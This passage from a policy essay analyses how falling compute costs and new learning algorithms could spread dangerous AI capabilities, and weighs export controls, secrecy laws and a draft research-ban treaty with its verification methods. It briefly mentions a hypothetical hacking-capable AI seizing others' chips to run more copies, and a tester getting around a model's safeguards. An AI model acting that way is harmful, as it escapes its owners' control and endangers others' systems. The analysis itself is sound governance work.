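The function fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. When either one improves, a given level of performance costs less, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance, which is called the performance effect.

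They illustrate the two effects with three actors who want the same "Capability X": a large investor, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and an individual. Their example has no figures, so suppose the three can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000 on a training run. Suppose also that X would cost $5 billion today, and that improvements in chips and algorithms together cut the cost tenfold each year.

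Nobody can afford X at the start. After one year it costs $500 million, and the large investor can train a model that has it. The secondary actor can do so in the third year, when the cost reaches $5 million, and the individual in the sixth, when it reaches $5,000. But by the third year, the large investor's $1 billion buys what would have cost $1 trillion at the start, which is 200 times what X required.

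If X is dangerous, the world has two years between the first model that has it and the first one outside the largest companies. In general the gap is

ln(ratio of the budgets) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

If one developer's budget is 100 times another's, it reaches a given capability 4.2 years earlier when costs fall 3-fold a year, and a little over one year earlier when they fall 60-fold. Rapid progress therefore makes a capability cheap sooner and leaves less time to prepare for that. Pilz and colleagues hold the budgets fixed in this example, but leading companies have increased their spending faster than everyone else, which gives the leader the capability earlier and lengthens the gap.

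### What the lead could be used for

During the gap, only a few companies can train such a model, so governments can watch them closely. Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test each new model for dangerous abilities and report the results to governments. If a model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, for instance, officials could use the time before small groups had a similar model to tighten controls on laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen orders.

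The leaders could also use their stronger models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do so that the owners can repair them. How well this works depends on the threat. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Some defenses would also need legal permission, since a system that protects a power grid may need access to the grid's networks and the authority to act without waiting for human approval.

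A leading developer can easily waste its lead. If it doesn't test thoroughly, it may discover a dangerous ability only after the public has access to it. If it publishes the weights, everyone who can run the model has the same abilities that day. The leading developers could agree to pause when they find something too dangerous, but the access effect would continue during the pause, so after a few years many more companies would have to join for it to hold.

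### When the largest investors are not first

The model assumes that every actor has the same methods and that more compute always produces more useful performance. A new core learner could make both assumptions false.

Suppose a dangerous system takes the equivalent of 5,000 units of compute with existing methods. The leading company has 1,000 units and a startup has 1. The startup finds a method that makes its compute 10,000 times as effective and keeps it secret. It now has the equivalent of 10,000 units and can build the system, while the leader still can't. Regulators would get no warning, because the startup's run would be a thousandth the size of the leader's ordinary runs.

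If the method leaks, the outcome depends on how it scales. If it works equally well at any size, the leader has the equivalent of 10 million units and can probably defend against whatever the startup built. If the gain shrinks to 10× at the leader's size, the leader has the equivalent of 10,000 units, the same as the startup, despite having a thousand times as many chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar case in which performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer company can't gain much by spending more on one.

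The record so far mostly favors large developers. The transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, came from Google. A company with more chips can also test more ideas, whether people or AI systems think of them. But Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of learner will come from the work of researchers who play with toy models and publish the results. If he is right, the discovery may come from people who have never used a large cluster.

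Narrow systems are another exception. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. They worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. A compute threshold low enough to cover such a tool would also cover thousands of student projects.

### If training fits on a gaming card

Controlling hardware would do almost nothing to prevent training if a dangerous system needed only a consumer GPU. The learner Byrnes expects would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is 1/500 of the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of California's. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and people already own far more. A card running in a bedroom uses less electricity than a space heater. To stop such training, governments would have to confiscate ordinary computers or inspect what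 people run on them. They would face a similar problem in Bostrom's thought experiment, where people can make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and batteries.

Manufacturers could try to build limits into new cards, but users have bypassed similar limits before. In 2021 Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards so that more would go to gamers. It then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it on the others. Neural network training would be harder to block without spoiling the card for games. Mining is a single, well-known calculation, whereas training consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers, which modern games also do.

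Controls might still help for a while if Greenblatt is right that the first versions of a new learner would need a large cluster. Governments could then watch the few groups able to run those versions. But each improvement would reduce the amount of hardware needed, and the controls would fail permanently once a version could run on hardware that people already had at home.

### The compute to run many copies

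A trained system also needs chips to run. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer's compute limits how many copies it can run at once as well as how capable a model it can train. So even if governments couldn't prevent training, they might still limit how much a small group could do with the system.

This limit matters little for language models, because training one takes so much compute that anyone who can do it also has enough compute to run a large workforce of copies. If the model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP on 29,000 H100s uses 100 billion weights for each token, generating a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or two per weight. A chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would then produce 500 tokens a second, enough for 50 copies that each write ten tokens a second, which is faster than a person speaks. The whole cluster could therefore run about 1.4 million copies.

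Byrnes's figures give nearly the opposite result. He expects one gaming GPU to run one system at human speed, so an H100 could run perhaps five. At the training speed used above, ten H100s could train the system in about two months, but they could then run only about 50 copies. A million copies would need 200,000 H100s, which would cost more than $14 million a day to rent at $3 an hour each. A hobbyist could build the system but not run it on the scale of a large company or a government. Defenders with big data centers could run thousands of copies for each of the hobbyist's.

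Limiting someone to fifty copies of an expert-level model protects against some harms more than others. Defrauding millions of people individually would take a great many copies, but designing a pathogen might take only one. The computing power needed to run a model also falls over time. If better algorithms alone cut it 3-fold a year, the ten chips that now run fifty copies could run about 4,000 after four years.

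The limit also depends on the group using only the chips it pays for. A system skilled at hacking could take over other people's chips, and the first few would help it take over more. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level systems by the time anyone knows how to build one. In that case, a small group's budget would matter less than how well the owners of large data centers secured them.

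The owners of large computing clusters are still few enough to regulate. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify who their customers are, monitor suspicious activity, and develop ways to shut down a harmful model quickly. A cloud company that took these steps could notice when an unknown customer or an intruder began using ten thousand chips, but it could not detect a two-month training run on ten.

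## Laws and agreements that restrict algorithmic knowledge

If ten chips were enough to train a dangerous system, a government that wanted to slow the spread of such systems would have to control knowledge of the method. It could ask researchers not to publish, require a license before anyone shares the method with foreigners, classify it as a state secret, or forbid the research that might lead to it. The stricter options would block more of the ways the method could spread but would also interfere more with ordinary science.

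### Voluntary restraint in publishing

AI researchers have argued about publication since February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to produce fake news and spam in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and others complained that it kept academics from studying the model. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

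OpenAI withheld the larger models' weights, the data and the training code, but its paper described the method, a slightly modified transformer. Withholding the rest delayed a public copy by about six months. We can infer little from this about what would happen if a company withheld a method that nobody else knew.

In 2020 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, published a more general account of when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would soon have had the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication lets more people work on a fix, and if the fix spreads quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about disclosure from computer security. Publishing a software flaw usually leads the vendor to repair it, but many misuses of AI exploit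 people or institutions, which take longer to change than software.

On this account, the case for withholding a new core learner is strongest if it is cheap to train and hard to find. Publishing it would then give attackers a usable method they would otherwise lack, and defenders would have nothing to patch. Withholding it would achieve much less if rivals would find the method within months. Anthropic and OpenAI's response to the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, a public warning without published methods, fits this reasoning.

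Voluntary restraint can fail because a single group declines to take part, as Joliot's did in 1939. If 20 groups found a method and each independently had a 90 percent chance of withholding it, the chance that all of them would withhold it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Everyone would notice if a group published the method, but by then it would be too late to do anything about it.

Leading American companies already withhold most of their best methods for commercial reasons, so a norm against publishing would change little for them. It would hurt academics much more, because they need publications to get jobs and grants. If Byrnes is right that the next core learning algorithm will come from researchers who experiment with toy models, the norm would have to hold among the researchers with the strongest reasons to publish.

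### The American exemption for published research

Export controls legally restrict information as well as goods, but American rules stop applying to most unclassified information once anyone can get it without restriction. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information qualifies if it is posted on a public website, and an algorithm qualifies if it is sent to a journal or an open conference with the intention of publishing it. A companion rule, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts research results that scientists intend to publish. Results that a company decides to keep proprietary can come under the controls.

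A company might need a license to explain a secret learning algorithm to one engineer in Shanghai, but not to post it publicly. It would need the license only if officials had put the algorithm in a controlled category or restricted the recipient. This is a reasonable way to protect open science while keeping commercial secrets from rival countries, but it is almost exactly backward for preventing proliferation, because posting the algorithm would spread it much further than explaining it to one person.

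The exemption excludes some published encryption software, as well as files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun. Officials could try to exclude ready-to-run training code too. But a book about how guns work is still exempt, and a similar rule for AI would be easy to get around, because coding agents could turn a plain-English description of the algorithm into code. A rule that also covered such descriptions would face the free-speech objections that Bernstein raised about encryption.

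### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day. Public consultation closed on November 15.

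The draft would ban some exports and require licenses for others. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the banned exports include the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense or core government work. According to a Chinese magazine article by 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model's core technology would need an export license if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The article gives separate tests for agents, including whether at least 60 can work together at once.

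Nearly all of these tests measure a finished system. The learner that Byrnes expects would take about 1/5,000 of the compute in the first test. The ranking test would cover it if it performed well enough, but only after someone had trained a model with it and compared that model with others. By then the method might have been circulating for months.

Like the American rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Rong applies this exemption to particular models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion weights, but their open versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the top ten, is also exempt because anyone can download it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it gets no exemption. It is less clear how officials would treat a new open-source release that meets one of the draft's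 tests for control. The ministry has promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, so it may want to see some of them before they are released.

The draft seems aimed mainly at companies that take their technology abroad. 荣 connects it to Manus, a Chinese AI agent startup that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Officials could much more easily miss an engineer who emigrates knowing an algorithm than a sale of that size.

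The commerce ministry also says it wants to prevent misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own, a reason closer to the fear of proliferation. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Chinese developers publish more of their methods than American ones do, so ending the exemption for open releases would probably slow the spread of algorithms more than all 23 entries on the list. Those developers would also lose many of the foreign users they gained through open releases.

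### The American measures of June 2026

The United States targeted particular models rather than kinds of technology. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days of review before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

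Officials restricted access to Fable with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license and takes effect without public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the restriction as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model. The government said a tester had gotten around Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find.

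The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The administration had lifted them by June 30, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict one company's model while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. Restrictions on a secret learning algorithm that only one company had would not face that problem until a rival discovered the algorithm.

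The letter's legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who chats with a model never sees its weights, design or source code, so it is hard to call the chat a release of technology. The government could answer that a rival can distill the model from its replies. But the export rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

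The law would apply much more clearly to a learning algorithm than to a chatbot. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, and an engineer who explains an algorithm at a whiteboard has plainly released it. Officials could probably use a similar letter to stop a company from sharing a secret method with foreigners, if they knew the method existed. They would have more trouble stopping the company from publishing it, because of the exemption for published information.

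Such a letter could also do real damage inside the company. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems the government is worried about, and would make it harder to hire foreign talent. A control on the algorithm would affect even more people, since everyone who works on training needs to know the algorithm.

The government has kept reviewing new models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at officials' request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the program is now voluntary in name only, and that secret rules would let a president hold back one company's model while approving a favored competitor's. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework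 was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Reviewers who test a finished model might notice that it was surprisingly good and ask how the company had trained it. A month's warning would help only if the company that found the method was one of the few that take part.

### Secrecy by law

A government could go further and make the method a state secret, whoever discovered it. American law already does this for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this doctrine, which lawyers call "born secret", as a precedent for keeping AI algorithms from spreading. It also cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the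 government forbid publication of a patent application if publishing it could harm national security.

The second law would rarely apply, because a company that wants to keep an algorithm secret doesn't file for a patent. In 1978 the National Security Agency used the law to have a secrecy order placed on a cipher invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the government withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. In 1981 a panel recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them, though Davida, who was a member, dissented. Some researchers cooperated, but the agency had no power to stop publication.

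A born-secret rule for AI would have to define which knowledge it covers. This is easier for nuclear weapons, because hardly anyone works out a bomb design by accident while doing something else. A rule that covered every method of making training more efficient would apply to thousands of papers a year and a good deal of ordinary programming. A narrow rule might miss the dangerous new algorithm, because nobody can describe it in advance.

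It is also unclear whether the rule would survive in court. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before any higher court had decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. A written algorithm has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than a file of model weights, and even whether weights count as speech is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not they turn out to be speech.

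If the rule survived, officials could prosecute leakers and require background checks, which would reduce leaks from companies that already had the method. The rule would not restrain a foreign laboratory that discovered the method independently. Safety researchers without clearances would also lose access to the method.

### Restricting the research itself

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025). Its draft treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would make it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 again. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about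 $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would make the limits on hardware ineffective. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3× improvement in methods per year. At that rate, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to a single H100 in two and a half years. At MIRI's later median estimate of 16× per year, it would take one year. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong in any case. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, and about entirely different kinds of AI that would need far less compute.

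The draft restricts research that advances toward superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways to spread training over many distant computers. Governments would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. The limits would at first apply to certain kinds of machine learning, and would expand to other approaches if those began to seem likely to produce superintelligence. Self-driving cars and other specialized uses of AI would remain legal.

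Adding other approaches later is risky if Byrnes is right that a new learner will look useless until it is almost finished. The treaty's compute limits would also do little to restrict such a learner. By his figures, it needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is enough to require approval. But by Scher and colleagues' arithmetic, a group with 16 H100s could do that computation in about two weeks, on a cluster it would not have to declare.

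### How inspectors would look for a breach

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check whether people obey such a ban. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. His model for paying whistleblowers is the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty also lets member countries demand a search of any site at short notice, though none ever has.

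Companies that declared their work would face closer checks. Auditors might work in their offices full time, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Researchers would submit plans before starting and papers before publishing.

One check would be to monitor all large clusters and have inspectors allow only training methods they already know. A group might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to get the full benefit. The check would therefore work well against an improvement that depends on scale, like the transformer, but not against a learner that never needs a large cluster.

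The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher thinks that tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many could contribute to frontier research. He also expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research by the time any treaty takes effect. Copies of an AI system are much harder to find than people, and anyone can already download some capable models. The treaty could keep companies from releasing better ones, but people would still have the copies they had already saved.

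### Can a ban work if small experiments are invisible?

Much AI research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a 2025 study which found that about half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that regulating people who play with toy models and post their results online is "a hell of an ask". He thinks such regulation is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time.

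Supporters of a ban can reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. Most people and nearly all large companies obey laws that carry prison sentences, and investors avoid illegal businesses. Universities and grant agencies would stop paying for the work even if inspectors never visited a laboratory. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

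The table shows how much such a fall might help, measured by how long the safe cluster would take to shrink from 16 H100s to one. The longer time in each range assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to research effort. The shorter time assumes that it is proportional to the square root of effort, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work and the most productive ones might carry on.

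| Research effort that remains | If methods improved 3× a year before the ban | If they improved 16× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 8 to 25 years | 3 to 10 years |
| 1% | 25 to 250 years | 10 to 100 years |

So a ban that thousands of people secretly broke could still delay progress by a decade or more. I think this is a good argument against the claim that an unenforceable rule is useless, at least where progress comes from steadily improving known methods.

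A ban would be weaker against a single short discovery, because the people who are hardest to deter might be the ones who make it. As an invented example, suppose a new learner has a 6 percent chance of being found each year, half of it from large companies and half from individuals with toy models. If a ban stopped 95 percent of the companies' work but only half of the individuals', the yearly chance would fall to 0.15 + 1.5 = 1.65 percent, and the average wait would grow from about 17 years to about 61. If individuals ignored the ban completely, the wait would grow to only about 32 years. The calculation also leaves out AI systems, which could let each remaining individual do the work of a large team.

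### Other costs of restricting research

A detailed list of forbidden ideas would show people where to look. If a government banned one odd-looking line of research, people would infer that it probably works. Szilard faced the same problem in 1940. Inspectors could instead publish a list of approved methods, as Scher and colleagues suggest for the medium-sized training runs that their treaty allows. This list would contain only what everyone already knows. But it would make every new idea suspect, including harmless ones, and someone would have to decide which ones to add.

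Safety research is hard to separate from the research that a ban is meant to stop, because studying how a model learns can show how to make it learn faster. The draft treaty tries to deal with this by allowing some work under monitoring, but researchers have reasons to describe their projects as safety work, and many would sincerely believe that description. Byrnes complains that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describes the work in terms that appeal to safety advocates, such as "robustness" or even "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere and expects them to convince regulators.

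Accepting this objection completely would mean allowing either all of the research or none of it. A monitored category is probably still better than either, because a reviewer who understands the field can ask what a method does, whatever its inventor calls it. Reviewers would sometimes allow dangerous research and block harmless research. They would also be a small group of officials who knew every promising idea in the field, which would make them an attractive target for spies.

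Such restrictions would also harm science outside AI, because statisticians, neuroscientists and engineers all develop learning methods. A neuroscientist who worked out how the cortex learns might have committed a crime. Scher and colleagues hope that the harm outside AI would be negligible, but they concede that the limits within AI might have to be fairly broad. Scher also warns that a government could use enforcement tools such as lie detectors, sting operations and software that records what researchers do on their computers to suppress legitimate research or persecute its opponents.

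Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence could hold more power than any government has ever had. They also argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify measures that would normally be a bad idea. This argument is compelling to someone who accepts that figure and thinks the treaty would work, but there is much less reason to accept police supervision of mathematics if the risk is one in ten thousand or a secret government project would ignore the ban.

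Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence between governments. The United States and China took one such step in September 2026 when, according to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Either government could use the channel to warn the other that it had found a dangerous learning algorithm that needs little compute. It would have to decide how much to explain, because the details that make the warning credible might also let the other side copy the algorithm.
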